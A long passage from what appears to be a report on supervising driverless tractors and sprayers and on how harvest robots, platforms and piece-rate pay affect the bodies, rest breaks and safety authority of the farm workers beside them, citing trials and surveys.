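John Deere now owns GUSS, but it designed supervision of its own driverless tractor differently. The tractor pulls tillage tools, mostly across large, empty grain fields. It remains on limited release, and in November 2025 the company expected general availability in "low single-digit years", according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress* (2025). John Deere (2022) said at the launch that the farmer takes the tractor to the field, starts it by swiping a phone screen, and may then leave.

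John Deere's autonomous tractor stops when its cameras pick up an unknown object within about ten metres. At launch, the images went first to several reviewers, who looked at them independently and restarted the tractor if they all agreed that nothing was there. The whole process took about 23 seconds, according to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022). If the obstacle was real, the farmer got a notification and could send the tractor around the obstacle or come and move it. The Next Web (2022) described the reviewers as outside contractors in what was essentially a call centre.

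Deere later bought SparkAI, a company that combines software with human reviewers. A Deere project manager told Miller (2023), in *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech*, that the reviewers could clear a false stop without notifying the grower, who would get a report of the stops at the end of the job. More recent accounts focus on the farmer's role. A Deere manager told AgriNews (2025), for instance, that farmers can tell the tractor to go around an obstacle. A buyer should ask whether reviewers still clear stops first.

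Having a remote reviewer handle stops without notifying the farmer makes sense when the tractor is working an empty field and the grower is asleep, since shadows or blowing debris probably cause most stops. It would be much riskier with a crew nearby. The reviewer knows what a false stop usually looks like but may have no idea that six people are eating lunch behind the hedge, and the farmer, who knows where the crew is, doesn't hear about the stop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned about this split between understanding and responsibility.

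Extra reviewers don't help if a picker isn't visible on camera. The delay in reporting is also a problem. Shadows may have caused five false stops in the same corner, or people may have been crossing the field there to reach the toilets. A grower who reads about the stops that evening is too late to move the tractor.

Carbon Robotics, which makes laser weeders, also supplies remote supervisors for its customers' driverless tractors. Its staff in Richland, Washington, watch the tractors and take control when one meets something unexpected, such as an irrigation line or an animal, according to GeekWire. The company says trained operators monitor the tractors continuously, Precision Farming Dealer reports. Farms get skilled supervision overnight without hiring anyone. But the remote staff can't inspect a weeder in person, so someone at the farm still has to be on call.

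### How many machines one person can look after

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise before some must wait for attention. Robotics researchers estimate it with a short formula:

**fan-out = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1**

Neglect time is how long a machine runs well unattended. Interaction time is how long the supervisor takes to deal with each call for help, including noticing it, understanding it and getting there. If each machine runs for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of help, the supervisor can help five others in turn while one runs, and so can supervise six machines in total.

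Six machines is the maximum, though, and a poor target. Each machine's cycle lasts 24 minutes, and six four-minute calls fill all of it. Even if no two calls coincide, the supervisor has no time during the shift to check the map, answer the foreman or drink some water.

If two machines stop together, one gets help immediately. The other waits four minutes and then needs four minutes of help, so it stands still for eight. Long calls are worse because the schedule has no gap in which to catch up. If one takes six minutes instead of four, each of the other five machines waits two extra minutes on its next call.

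In practice, machines stop at irregular times, so the table below uses the same averages but with running times and help times that vary randomly, following exponential distributions. The supervisor answers calls in the order they arrive.

| Machines | Supervisor's time spent helping | Calls that come while the supervisor is busy | Average wait before help starts | Machines running, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
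| 2 | 32% | 17% | 0.7 min | 1.6 |
| 3 | 47% | 32% | 1.5 min | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 47% | 2.6 min | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 60% | 4.0 min | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 72% | 5.7 min | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 88% | 10.4 min | 4.6 |

If the machines' calls for help were perfectly timed, five of the six would be running at any moment. When calls come at random, only four are running on average, and nearly three-quarters of calls come while the supervisor is helping another machine. Adding two more machines to the six gets little more work done but nearly doubles the wait for help. On these figures, a farm that wants most calls answered immediately should give each supervisor no more than four machines.

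One person can supervise more machines with GUSS because its sprayers need help less often. Thompson said that a sprayer typically gets stuck at an obstacle like a power pole three times a day at most. If all eight sprayers got stuck three times, at five minutes a visit, the visits would take two hours, leaving time in a ten-hour day for blocked nozzles and pump faults. So supervising eight is plausible, but these are the maker's figures, for an orchard with nobody else in it. John Deere (2025) reports more than 250 GUSS machines and 500,000 autonomous hours, so many growers use the system, but running time doesn't measure how hard the supervisors worked. Buyers should ask for the number of calls per hour and the minutes per call.

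It is easy to underestimate interaction time by leaving out travel. At 2.2 mph, a sprayer covers four quarter-mile rows in about 27 minutes. If interaction time included only the two and a half minutes of filling, each refill truck could serve almost 12 sprayers according to the formula. GUSS assigns each truck four, presumably because the driver also has to reach each sprayer and refill the truck.

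Neglect time is easy to overestimate, because a machine can do bad work without stopping. A sprayer with a blocked nozzle may drive normally while missing one side of every tree. Neglect time should therefore end when the work falls below an acceptable standard, whether or not the machine has raised an alert.

Makers can raise neglect time by reducing false stops. Miller reports that Deere found its tractor was stopping for birds, so its engineers created an image category for them, called "floaters", and had the tractor drive on. This seems reasonable for birds, but with every such exception the maker decides what the tractor may ignore, so farms should ask for a list of them.

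A maker can also send the calls to remote reviewers first. Suppose a tractor stops every 20 minutes and the reviewers clear nine stops out of ten. The farmer now gets a call about every 200 minutes, so at four minutes a call, the formula gives a fan-out of 51. Nobody should give a farmer 51 tractors on that basis, because the reviewers are doing most of the supervising and their workload sets a limit that the farmer can't see.

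### Which machine to help first

The fan-out formula doesn't account for where the machines are, which matters when someone has to walk to them. Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell (2022) studied this case in *Traversing Supervisor Problem*, with small robots that drive between crop rows and get stuck on fallen plants or dense weeds. A remote driver can't free them, so the supervisor has to choose which to visit first.

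Ji and colleagues gave each stopped robot a value equal to the extra distance it would probably travel if someone freed it. Their software searched for the route through the stopped robots with the highest total value, after a penalty for walking time. It sent the supervisor to the first robot on that route, then recalculated. The researchers compared this method with four simpler rules on simulated farms, using five field layouts and ten runs for each combination of layout, reliability and fleet size.

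With six robots of the least reliable kind, the job took an average of 906 time steps with the planned route, 929 with the rule of going to the nearest stopped robot, and 1,190 with the rule of going to the one with the highest immediate value. Planning saved less than 3% compared with the nearest-first rule, and about 5% when the robots were more reliable. If nobody is in danger, a farm without route-planning software can have its supervisor start with the nearest stopped machine and lose little time.

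Nine robots finished the same field only 22% sooner than four. The supervisor was away from the control centre for about 98% of the time with four robots and 99% with nine, so the extra robots probably spent most of their time waiting. This fits the pattern in the table, although the unreliable robots failed far more often than a commercial machine should, with up to a 20% chance of getting stuck in each small patch of field. No people took part either, and the simulated supervisor never got tired or went the wrong way.

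A GUSS supervisor faces the same conflict between travelling and watching. While he steers one sprayer around a pole, he has little attention left for the laptop. At 2.2 mph, each of the other seven sprayers covers nearly 1,000 feet in five minutes.

### What the supervisor needs to see

Before helping a machine, the supervisor needs situation awareness: knowing what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. A driver in the seat gets much of this by looking around and feeling how the tool pulls. Ju, Mandel and colleagues (2021), in *Remote Observation of Field Work on the Farm*, found out how much of it a remote observer can recover. They fitted cameras to a tractor on one farm in New York State and watched remotely as a worker cultivated crops over ten sessions. The tractor steered itself along the rows, and a camera-guided cultivator lined itself up with the plants.

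The researchers used views of the driver, the ground ahead and the cultivator behind. They had expected at least one to be unnecessary, but needed all three. The front view showed obstacles, the weather and the ends of rows. Only the rear view showed whether the cultivator was working properly. They also had a live map and could send the driver questions that a computer read aloud in the cab.

Even with all this, the researchers missed things that the driver noticed. Once he called out "ROCK" and reached for the cultivator controls, though they could see no rock. He had spotted a patch of uncultivated soil, and explained that earlier drivers had probably lifted the tool there to avoid a rock. A remote supervisor with the same pictures would need to know the field or have a map with the patch marked.

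He also kept making small corrections to machines that were supposed to run themselves, especially early in the season. Later the plants were bigger, the cultivator followed them better, and he knew where he could trust it. A farm should therefore measure neglect time again as the crop grows. It may want to give each supervisor fewer machines in the first weeks, and later check whether the taller crop has made people harder to detect.

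These were preliminary findings from one tractor, and the observers were researchers with no responsibility for it. A supervisor of driverless tractors wouldn't need the view of the driver, but would have nobody in the cab to ask. Two views from each of eight machines make 16 pictures, more than anyone can watch, so the screen has to bring up the right one when something happens.

### What the supervisor needs to hear

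Sound can tell supervisors when to look. Kamboj, Ji and Driggs-Campbell (2022), in *Examining Audio Communication Mechanisms for Supervising Fleets of Agricultural Robots*, had 13 people from a university supervise five simulated robots while solving word-search puzzles, which stood in for the other work a farmer would be doing. Each run lasted about eight minutes and included 15 failures. Everyone tried four versions in random order:

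- a distinct sound for each robot, such as a siren or a splash
- short phrases, such as "Error at red"
- full sentences
- no sound, so that they had to keep glancing at the screen

Participants preferred the short phrases. On a seven-point scale, they rated the ease of diagnosing and fixing errors at 6.5 with phrases and 3.9 without sound. They rated how overwhelming the system felt at 1.9 with phrases and 4.6 without sound. Full sentences annoyed people, who tried to answer before the system had finished and then had to repeat themselves.

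It is less clear whether phrases helped anyone get more done. Participants found 1.73 words a minute with phrases and 1.44 in silence, but a difference that size could easily arise by chance in such a small group (p = 0.78). These results don't support Kamboj and colleagues' claim of improved productivity, but they do show that people find short phrases easier to work with.

A pickup next to a running sprayer is much louder than a quiet room, and farm supervisors may go an hour without a call instead of getting two a minute. The speech recogniser also misheard commands, particularly from people whose first language wasn't English, who would make up much of the crew on many farms. It seems safer to have the system speak and the supervisor answer by pressing a button.

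### Ranking the alarms

In the GUSS account, the example of a red alert is low pump pressure. That is an expensive fault, but if red also meant "possible person in the row", a supervisor looking at two red icons would have to open both to learn which could wait. Alarms should rank danger to people above everything else, however much chemical is going to waste. One workable order, which follows from these cases but would need testing on the farm, is:

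| Rank | Alert | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Possible person, bumper contact or emergency stop | Leave every other call, look, and phone or radio someone nearby |
| 2 | Link lost or picture frozen | Treat the machine as if it might still be moving, and warn anyone near it |
| 3 | Machine still moving but working badly | Stop it now or at the end of the row |
| 4 | Machine stopped at a known object | Help the nearest first |
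| 5 | Refill or end of route coming up | Nothing yet; the map shows it without a sound |

A top-ranked alert should name the machine and the reason in a few words, such as "Sprayer three, person ahead", and repeat until somebody answers. If the supervisor has left the screen to free another machine, the alert has to reach them by phone or radio. If nobody answers within a minute, it should go to a second person the farm named before the shift.

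The main screen can be fairly plain. It needs to show whether each machine is moving, stopped or out of contact, why, and where the machine will go next. Opening an alert should bring up the view ahead, the view of the tool and footage of the seconds before the stop, with the time on each picture. Without the time, a supervisor could mistake a frozen picture of an empty row for a live one and think the row is still clear, which makes a frozen picture more dangerous than a blank one.

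### Handing over control

Misunderstandings are most likely when control passes from one person to another. A supervisor who thinks a mechanic has finished with a sprayer can tap Resume and hurt him while he is still kneeling beside it. The machine should therefore accept commands from one person at a time, show everyone who that is, and stay stopped until the next person has confirmed taking over. The GUSS sprayer already has part of this. A switch on the machine changes it from autonomous to manual mode, and people nearby can tell the mode from its lights, which stay on in manual and flash in autonomous. A horn gives four seconds' warning before it moves.

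At a shift change, the outgoing supervisor should tell the incoming one where the crews are, which alerts are still open and which machines have been acting oddly. Local knowledge, such as the location of a buried rock, should be marked on the map, because the next supervisor may never have driven that field.

Remote restarts need a stricter rule when workers are around. In a field that nobody can enter, a reviewer who has only the tractor's pictures could reasonably decide that it stopped for a shadow and restart it. In other fields, someone who knows where the crew is should decide, and farm staff should see every stop as it happens, even if it needs no action.

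### When the link drops

In the 2020 account, a GUSS sprayer that loses contact continues to its next refill point with its own safety systems still running, then stops and waits. With the long rows in the refill example, it could drive a mile over 27 minutes without a supervisor. In a closed orchard, the main harm may be some bad spraying. Continuing without a supervisor among pickers would be unacceptable, and from January 2027 the European rule that a machine cannot operate without an active supervisory function will prohibit it for new machines.

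Stopping immediately means that a single fault can stop the whole fleet. If the supervisor's laptop loses its signal, all eight sprayers stop together. A sudden wind or a dust cloud can also stop them all. If the supervisor then spends four minutes on each sprayer, the last one waits 28 minutes. The fan-out formula leaves out these shared causes, so a farm should rehearse stopping the entire fleet and time a careful restart.

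When the link returns, the machines should stay where they are. The supervisor needs to see what happened during the outage and check each machine before restarting it. A farm should disable any "Resume all" button in a field with workers, even though it would save a lot of time.

### What supervision costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor costs €30 an hour, that each machine earns €40 for every hour it works and costs €15 an hour to own, and that machines stop at random as in the table. With one supervisor per machine, as California effectively requires when workers are present, the farm loses about €12 an hour on each machine, unless the supervisor can do other useful work at the same time. The total profit per supervisor is about €30 an hour with four machines, €38 with five and €42 with six. With eight, it falls to €36 because the extra machines spend so much time waiting.

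A similar calculation shows when it pays to leave a machine unwatched. Paul Mikesell, who runs Carbon Robotics, told GeekWire that a farmer might leave a tractor for eight hours and return to find that it had stopped after 45 minutes. At €40 an hour, the 7.25 lost hours cost €290. Watching one tractor for the whole shift costs €240, so it pays if such a stop happens nearly every day but not if it happens every other day. Sharing a supervisor among four tractors costs only €60 per tractor, so it pays even if the stop happens about one day in four. Less supervision is therefore cheapest where stops are rare or short, and sharing a supervisor among several machines makes more sense where stops are frequent and long.

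These sums include only lost machine time and wages. Four minutes of waiting costs €2.67 whether the machine has stopped for a fallen plant or for a picker whose sleeve is caught in it. The planning method of Ji and colleagues has the same gap. It values a visit to a robot by how far the robot will travel afterwards, so a robot stopped against a person near the end of its route could be visited last. Their planner also made robots wait longer than the nearest-first rule did, because the wait sometimes saved the supervisor a walk.

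Pricing injuries would work no better here than in the melon calculation, so the farm should set a safety limit first. It decides how long a top-ranked alert may go unanswered, tests how many machines one supervisor can handle within that time on a bad day, and compares costs only for machine counts that meet the limit. The added safety may be fairly cheap. In the example, going from six machines to four costs about €11 an hour and cuts the average wait for help from 5.7 minutes to 2.6.

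## Fitting the machine to the bodies and pace of the workers beside it

Robots and platforms can take over some of the work that wears farm workers out, such as carrying trays and climbing ladders, but the remaining work may then fill more of the day. A picker who no longer has to carry strawberries to the edge of the field may spend that time bent over, picking more of them.

Much of the fruit for the fresh market still has to be picked by hand. *CLASP* (2026) reports on a blueberry robot whose gripper harvested 32 berries a minute, 90% of them mature, while a human picker harvested 55 a minute, 98% of them mature. Leaves and stems also hid all but 29 of 72 clusters from the robot's main camera. For now, most machines used in these crops change the tasks around picking.

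### The load before the machine arrives

Strawberry pickers normally stay stooped or crouched for the length of a row. In *Rest break interventions in stoop labor tasks*, Faucett, Meyers and colleagues (2007) report a survey of 52 pickers at one Californian farm. At the end of the season, 70% had pain or discomfort in the middle or lower back, and 30% had it in their legs. Pickers spend up to 22% of harvest time walking with their trays.

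Apple pickers climb down ladders with up to 20 kg of fruit in a bag on their chest, and they fill and empty the bag about every three minutes. Slopes add to the strain. *Ergonomic Risk Factors for Musculoskeletal Disorders among Ethnic Lychee–Longan Harvesting Workers* found that sloping land was associated with musculoskeletal disorders in every part of the body among Thai fruit harvesters, who use ladders three to five metres long.

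Tractor drivers sit on a vibrating machine all day, and whole-body vibration is an established cause of back trouble. A driverless tractor ends this exposure for its former driver, but not for people who ride on a moving platform. The platform trial described below could not have detected vibration because its sensors took only five readings a second.

### Strawberry robots and the walk to the edge of the field

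The University of California, Davis, ran the strawberry trial with six pickers and two robots over two days in November 2020. *Predictive Scheduling of Collaborative Mobile Robots for Improved Crop-transport Logistics* explains how it worked. Each picker pushed a cart that weighed her tray. When six of the tray's eight boxes were full, she pressed a button on the cart. Software then predicted when and where she would fill the tray and sent a robot ahead to meet her. She walked a short distance to the robot, loaded the full tray, took an empty one and pressed another button to send the robot back.

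On the first day, the crew filled 41 trays with the robots' help. Non-productive time, the time between finishing one tray and starting the next, fell by more than half, and harvesting efficiency rose by about 12%. On the second day, when the fruit was sparser, the crew filled 24 trays. Non-productive time fell by 33%, and efficiency rose by 8.8%. The overall reduction of nearly 60% in the dissertation's summary fits the first day much better than the second.

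The comparison is also indirect. The grower would not accept a trial that randomly split the field between robots and ordinary harvesting, so the researchers estimated each picker's walking time without robots from five or six timed walks per person in an earlier session.

"Harvesting efficiency" in this trial means the share of time that pickers spend picking. A rise helps the grower's output, but it also means pickers spend more of the day bent over. In a campus test with the real robots and six simulated pickers, the share rose from 78% to 87%, which would add about 43 minutes of picking to an eight-hour shift. The trial assessed the robots on non-productive time and efficiency, neither of which shows whether they reduced back pain.

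The University of Lincoln's RASberry project tried the Thorvald robot with strawberry pickers in open fields and in polytunnels (long tunnels covered in plastic). The account in *Human-Robot Interaction* gives no figures for walking, lifting or strain. Together, the two projects provide fair evidence that robots can reduce walking, but almost none about how pickers feel afterwards.

### Orchard platforms and the crew on the ground

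An orchard platform carries several pickers slowly between the trees, so they can reach the upper fruit without ladders. A second crew follows on foot and picks the low fruit. According to *Damage–Safety Trade-Offs in the Transition of Apple Harvesting Methods*, many regard platforms as the intermediate step with the best near-term commercial prospects.

In *Comparisons of physical exposure between workers harvesting apples on mobile orchard platforms*, Thamsuwan, Galvin and colleagues (2020) compared 24 men in one orchard in Washington State. Eight used ladders, eight rode the platform and eight picked from the ground. Each man wore motion sensors on his arms and torso for a full shift. The table gives the median share of work time in each posture.

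| Posture | Ladder | Platform | Ground crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant arm raised above 90° | 2.3% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Back bent forward more than 20° | 5.1% | 9.0% | 32.0% |
| Back bent forward more than 30° | 1.3% | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Thamsuwan and colleagues found that the platform reduced overhead reaching by only about five minutes in an eight-hour day, and they warn that this may not matter in practice. The difference for the ground crew is much larger, at 32% of a shift, or more than two and a half hours.

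Thamsuwan and colleagues recommend rotating workers between the platform and the ground. That would share the bending fairly but might not reduce it. Based on the medians, a worker who spent half the shift in each job would probably be bent more than 20° for about 100 minutes, compared with about 25 minutes for someone on a ladder.

These figures are rough. Each group had only eight men, and the ground crew was about six centimetres taller on average, so they may have had to bend further for low fruit. The torso sensors may also have slipped during the day. But the pattern is plausible, because a ladder picker works the whole height of the tree and a ground picker picks only the lowest part.

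Platforms do clearly reduce accidents, because workers wear a harness that keeps them from falling and no longer climb ladders. APAL, the Australian apple and pear industry body, agrees that platforms reduce the risks of traditional harvesting but says they create new ones. Platforms are also expensive and unsuitable for steep ground, where carrying fruit and ladders is hardest on the body.

Picking faster can increase the load on workers' arms. *Damage–Safety Trade-Offs* describes a redesigned fruit distributor, the part that spreads apples into the bin, which doubled picking efficiency while keeping bruising within fresh-market limits. If each apple still takes one reach, workers who pick twice as many apples an hour also reach twice as often. *Human-Robot Interaction* reports that trimming trees from a robotic platform was more than twice as fast as trimming from ladders. Some of the extra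 speed comes from time that people used to spend climbing and moving the ladder, when their arms got a break from trimming.

### When the robot takes away the rest

Suppose a picker works for eight hours, not counting her meal and legal rest breaks. She used to spend 10 minutes filling each tray and two minutes walking to deliver it, so in a shift she completed 40 trays, with 400 minutes of picking and 80 of walking. A robot now collects every tray, and she picks for the full eight hours. She earns €3 a tray. These figures are illustrative.

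| Arrangement | Picking | Walking or resting | Trays | Pay at €3 a tray | Pay at €2.50 a tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She carries her own trays | 400 min | 80 min | 40 | €120 | €100 |
| The robot carries them, no extra rest | 480 min | 0 min | 48 | €144 | €120 |
| The robot carries them, 5 minutes' rest an hour | 440 min | 40 min | 44 | €132 | €110 |

The robot adds 80 minutes of picking, or 20%, and removes every interruption between scheduled breaks. If those breaks come every two hours, the picker's longest unbroken spell of stooping rises from 10 minutes to 120.

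At €3 a tray, she earns 20% more for picking 20% longer, provided she can keep up her speed. But the farm might reason that the robot has made the job easier and cut the rate to €2.50. She would then earn €120, the same as before the robot arrived, for an extra 80 minutes bent over. If she also rested for five minutes an hour, she would earn €110, less than before, while still picking for 40 minutes longer.

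Under piece-rate pay, a worker who needs rest therefore loses money by taking it. Each five-minute break costs her €1.50, the original rate for half a tray. The farm could pay her normal earnings during breaks, which would cost €12 a shift. She would then earn €144, and the farm would pay about €3.27 a tray but still get four more trays a day than before.

Walking with a full tray gives a picker a partial rest because she can straighten her back and stop repeating the same hand movements. But a tray weighed about 4.5 kg in the Davis trial, and a picker with sore knees may be glad to give up the walk. If the walk takes her past the drinking water, the robot should carry water as well as trays.

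The example assumes a robot that works perfectly. The Davis robots removed only part of the non-productive time, and pickers still had to load their trays. But a grower can use the time saved to hire fewer people. In one simulation from the same dissertation, 25 pickers with at least seven robots harvested faster than 30 pickers without any, so each picker in the smaller crew harvested on average over 20% more in the same time.

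### Putting the rest back

Faucett and colleagues tested extra rest breaks with 66 strawberry pickers in California. They randomly assigned 30 to take a five-minute break in every hour that had no other break, which added 20 minutes of rest a day. The other 36 had only the breaks that the law required. Over three days, including one before the extra breaks began, pain and similar symptoms improved for 14 pickers in the group with extra breaks and worsened for four. In the other group, symptoms improved for six and worsened for 14.

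Fatigue didn't differ significantly between the groups. The pickers with extra breaks harvested slightly less, but they had harvested less before the trial too. They were also about six years younger on average, which may have helped them recover.

A second trial had a stronger design because all 32 participants tried both schedules. They were nursery workers who knelt or squatted to graft young citrus trees. Their symptom scores averaged about 16 without the extra breaks, and 4 or 9 with them, depending on the group. Both groups grafted fewer trees in the second period, whichever schedule they were on, so the effect on output is unclear. Workers and managers decided to keep the breaks, including for piece-rate work, but shortened them to three minutes.

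Even shorter breaks may help. The University of Alberta's *Short rest breaks could break workplace cycle of fatigue injury* (2024) describes a laboratory study in which people moved boxes with and without a break of up to a minute every 10 minutes. The breaks significantly reduced muscle fatigue. Moving boxes strains the body differently from picking strawberries, but this timing would suit a harvest-aid robot because pickers in the Davis trial took about nine minutes to fill a tray on the first day and 15 on the second.

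HSE's *Reducing duration of exposure*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends building short breaks into the task. The Davis software schedules robots to minimise pickers' waiting time. A farm could instead have the robot arrive a minute after the tray is full. In the example above, this would give the picker about 44 minutes upright during the shift, with roughly the same output as five minutes' rest an hour. But unless the farm pays for that minute, pickers will reasonably see a slow robot that is costing them money.

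### One machine, several people's pace

A robot that serves one picker at a time can adjust to each picker's pace, but a conveyor or platform makes everyone move at the same speed. When growers tried mobile conveyors in strawberry fields, the machines had to move slowly enough for the slower pickers, so the faster ones lost time. Growers have been slow to adopt these conveyors partly because they improve efficiency only slightly.

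People in one crew can work at very different speeds. The slowest of the six Davis pickers walked at 0.49 metres a second with a full tray, and the fastest at 1.02. Picking speeds may vary more or less than walking speeds, but no single machine speed is likely to suit all six people. If the farm sets the machine to the average, about half of them have to hurry all day.

One of the four pickers on the platform in Washington controlled its speed. Thamsuwan and colleagues describe this as workers controlling their own pace, but that was not necessarily true of the other three. The orchard paid by the amount picked, so a fast picker had a reason to keep the platform moving even if a slower colleague was missing fruit.

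### The strain of watching

Supervisors, by contrast, may sit still for hours concentrating on screens, which the EU's ergonomics rule discourages. Research on office work suggests that breaks help them too. In *A Field Study of Supplementary Rest Breaks for Data-Entry Operators*, 42 workers alternated every four weeks between their usual breaks and a schedule that added a five-minute break to each hour without one. They had significantly less eyestrain and discomfort with the extra breaks.

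Unlike someone entering data, who can stop for five minutes without consequences, a supervisor can't leave running sprayers unattended. Each of the supervisor's breaks therefore needs either a second person to take over or a planned pause of the machines. A farm that budgets for only one supervisor per fleet probably hasn't allowed for these breaks.

Field workers need controls that work with gloves, noise and bad weather. Voice commands are as unreliable for them as for supervisors, and gestures have problems too. Benos and colleagues report that cameras that read hand gestures work poorly in changing light or with several people in view, and that gloves with built-in sensors restrict movement. A large button avoids most of these problems. The farm should test it with the thickest gloves the crew wears, at both the start and end of a shift.

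### Milking robots and the night alarm

Dairy farmers have worked with robots for longer than most growers. For *Occupational Health and Safety of Finnish Dairy Farmers Using Automatic Milking Systems*, Karttunen, Rautiainen and Lunner-Kolstrup (2016) surveyed 228 farmers who had previously milked with conventional equipment. Of these farmers, 98.2% said the robots had reduced physical strain. The relief was greatest in the knees, hands, forearms and shoulders.

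On 85.5% of the farms, someone still carried away milk unfit for sale in buckets of 20 to 30 litres every day, and 66.2% of farmers found handling it a strain. Farmers also said that training young cows to use the robot was a common injury risk, because it brings people close to nervous animals.

The mental effects were much more mixed. Stress fell for 47.8% of farmers, rose for 31.6% and didn't change for 19.7%. Most said that milking had become less monotonous and hurried, but they had exchanged fixed milking times for a machine that could send an alarm at any hour. Night alarms caused stress for 71.5%, compared with only 27.2% for alarms during waking hours. Being on standby around the clock caused stress for 51.7%.

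Only 12.7% of farmers had night alarms at least once a week, so well over half of all the farmers found them stressful despite having few or none in a month. Knowing that the phone may ring seems to be a burden in itself. Better alarm ranking would reduce unnecessary calls, but the farmer would still be on call.

Sharing the standby duty is the obvious remedy, but it requires someone else who can manage the robot. Trusting hired or relief workers with this stressed 67.6% of farmers. A few farmers were considering a return to conventional milking, partly because permanent standby was too much for one person.

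Only about a quarter of the farms replied to the survey, and farmers had to compare the robots with their memory of earlier work. Of those who had installed a robot that year, 71.4% reported less stress, compared with 45.5% of those with longer experience, perhaps because the relief fades or because newer robots are better. Everyone surveyed was an owner-operator, who benefits directly when the robot saves labour. A hired worker who answers the same alarm at 3 a.m. may have less say over it and get nothing extra, so a farm should pay workers for standby and limit how many nights in a row they are on call.

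### Letting workers set the machine

Most of these problems are easier to manage if the people next to the machine can adjust it. Benos and colleagues list predictability and a sense of control among the things that make people feel safe around robots. That supports giving workers control in general, but the evidence for particular controls is uneven.

The Davis trial shows that pickers can call a robot themselves in a commercial field. The software sent a robot only to pickers who pressed a button, and the robot stayed still until the picker sent it away. The trial didn't compare this with robots that came uncalled, so it doesn't show how much the button itself helped.

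To avoid long waits, the software could also reject a picker's call if walking would take less time than waiting for the robot. But someone with a bad back may prefer to wait three minutes rather than carry another tray, so pickers should be able to override a rejection, at least for part of the day. Calling before the tray is full also shortens the wait, because the robot takes between one and three and a half minutes to travel 100 metres from the collection station at the trial's range of speeds.

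A worker on the Washington platform could control its speed while picking, but the researchers didn't test whether that reduced strain. A safe version would let any worker slow the machine and let nobody exceed the limit set by its stopping distance. Giving everyone a way to slow the machine conflicts with individual piece rates, because when one person does so, the others earn less. Sharing pay across the crew would reduce this conflict, though it could also turn the crew against its slowest member.

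None of the trials described here compared following distances, so the crew has to find the most comfortable one from experience. The minimum has to come from the braking calculation. Under the earlier assumptions, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second needs about 1.3 metres to stop. In a campus test with 20 trays, the software's predictions of where the picker would be were also off by about 3.5 metres on average, so a robot that drove to the predicted spot could end up where she is standing. It should stop short of that spot and let her call it closer with a wave or a button.

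If the robot waits five metres further away, a picker who fills 48 trays a day walks an extra 480 metres, half of it carrying a full tray. At the Davis pickers' typical speed, this takes about 10 minutes. She may not mind, since she previously lost 80 minutes to walking.

Rest breaks have the best evidence of any measure here, but a pause button alone would probably not secure them. Faucett and colleagues note that piece-rate workers often skip breaks they are entitled to, and that people who choose their own breaks tend to return to work before they have fully recovered. In their trials, a whistle started and ended each break for everyone. A farm could stop the machine at fixed times for paid breaks for the whole crew, and also provide a button for anyone who needs a pause in between. Pauses must not count against workers in any productivity record, or nobody will use the button.

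The pause must also be separate from the emergency stop. If the two share a button, the crew will have to do a full inspection after every short rest and will soon start skipping the inspections. Even after a pause, only the person who paused the robot should be able to restart it, after looking underneath.

With a hold-to-run control, a machine moves only while someone presses a button or lever. If that person faints, trips or lets go, the machine stops. This gives the operator very direct control over a robot that has to move within arm's reach of people.

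Holding down a lever to keep the machine moving is also tiring. The worker can't pick with that hand, and the constant grip strains the forearm, especially in a cold, wet glove. For a harvest-aid robot that pulls alongside for 20 seconds at each of 48 trays, the worker holds the lever for 16 minutes a day. On a platform that creeps along all shift, it could be hours, and sooner or later somebody will tape the lever down. The control then looks safe to an inspector but no longer stops the machine when the operator falls.

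The trials described here didn't test such controls either. Based on these figures, it seems sensible to use them only for short movements close to people, and to size the lever for small hands as well as large ones. For longer movements, a sensor in the floor where the operator stands could stop the machine if they step off or fall. Standing on one spot for hours also causes aches, so the crew would still need to take turns.

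## Giving workers authority, training and a say

Buttons and levers let field workers stop a machine, but many workers could lose money or their job by using them. A picker on piece rates earns nothing while she waits for a platform to move again. If she works for a labour contractor, he or she can choose not to call her the next week. If her visa ties her to one employer, she may have to leave the country if she loses the job.

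### Why a worker might not press the button

None of the studies described here counted how often farm workers let a machine run despite seeing a reason to stop it. The closest evidence comes from Ontario, Canada, where *Migrant Farmworkers' Experiences of Agricultural Technologies* (2024) combined a survey of 108 workers with interviews of 22. Most of those surveyed came through government programmes that typically tie a worker to one employer, who also houses them. Ontario denies these workers the right to bargain collectively.

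Many of the workers are in greenhouses, where they finish a row, tap a watch or type an employee number at a terminal, and then enter the task and the number of boxes. Some employers show everyone's progress on a screen in the office. One man with 13 years in Canada said that if he can't finish in three days what others can, he goes home unpaid and a faster worker does his job on Thursday and Friday. Workers reported earning about $12 an hour for ten-hour days, so they would lose $240 to $360 over two or three unpaid days. Two workers mentioned a reward of $10 to $15 a fortnight for fast work.

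Another worker carried a phone that tracked his location. If he seemed too slow, his supervisor would ask, "Why did you stay still for so long?" A worker who stops a robot and waits for the check also stays still, and a system like this would count that time against the worker unless the farm excluded it.

The Ontario study can't show how common this fear is among farm workers, because the researchers recruited through community events and personal contacts, surveyed nearly all Mexican men, and openly aimed to support political change. The study also concerned tracking terminals, not robots. But it does show why some workers would expect to be penalized for a pause, whatever the reason for it.

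If workers don't report incidents, the safety record makes the work look safer than it is. According to Agri-Pulse, Laura Stock, a member of California's safety standards board, told a hearing that incident data would be "tremendously underreported" and that she would trust the data only if unions were involved. This was a prediction, but the Ontario interviews make it plausible.

Colleagues can also make stopping harder. If six people on one platform each earn €0.30 a minute, as in the earlier example, a five-minute stop costs the woman who pressed the button €1.50 and the other five €7.50 between them. If nobody was in danger, the others may blame her for their lost pay.

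### What fruit pickers want from robots

For *Harvesting Perspectives* (2025), Malik, Brandão and Coopamootoo of King's College London interviewed fruit pickers in the UK, a workforce with many migrants and seasonal labourers. They asked about privacy, safety, inclusion and how robots might change daily work, then grouped the answers by theme. Malik describes what the workers told them in *Muhammad Malik Explores Worker Perspectives on Agricultural Robots* (2025), an article from his doctoral training centre, STAI CDT.

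Workers described difficult and sometimes dangerous conditions. They wanted robots to take over heavy lifting, spot hazards and help in emergencies. They also worried that robots would bring more surveillance, and their ideas included robots designed to respect privacy.

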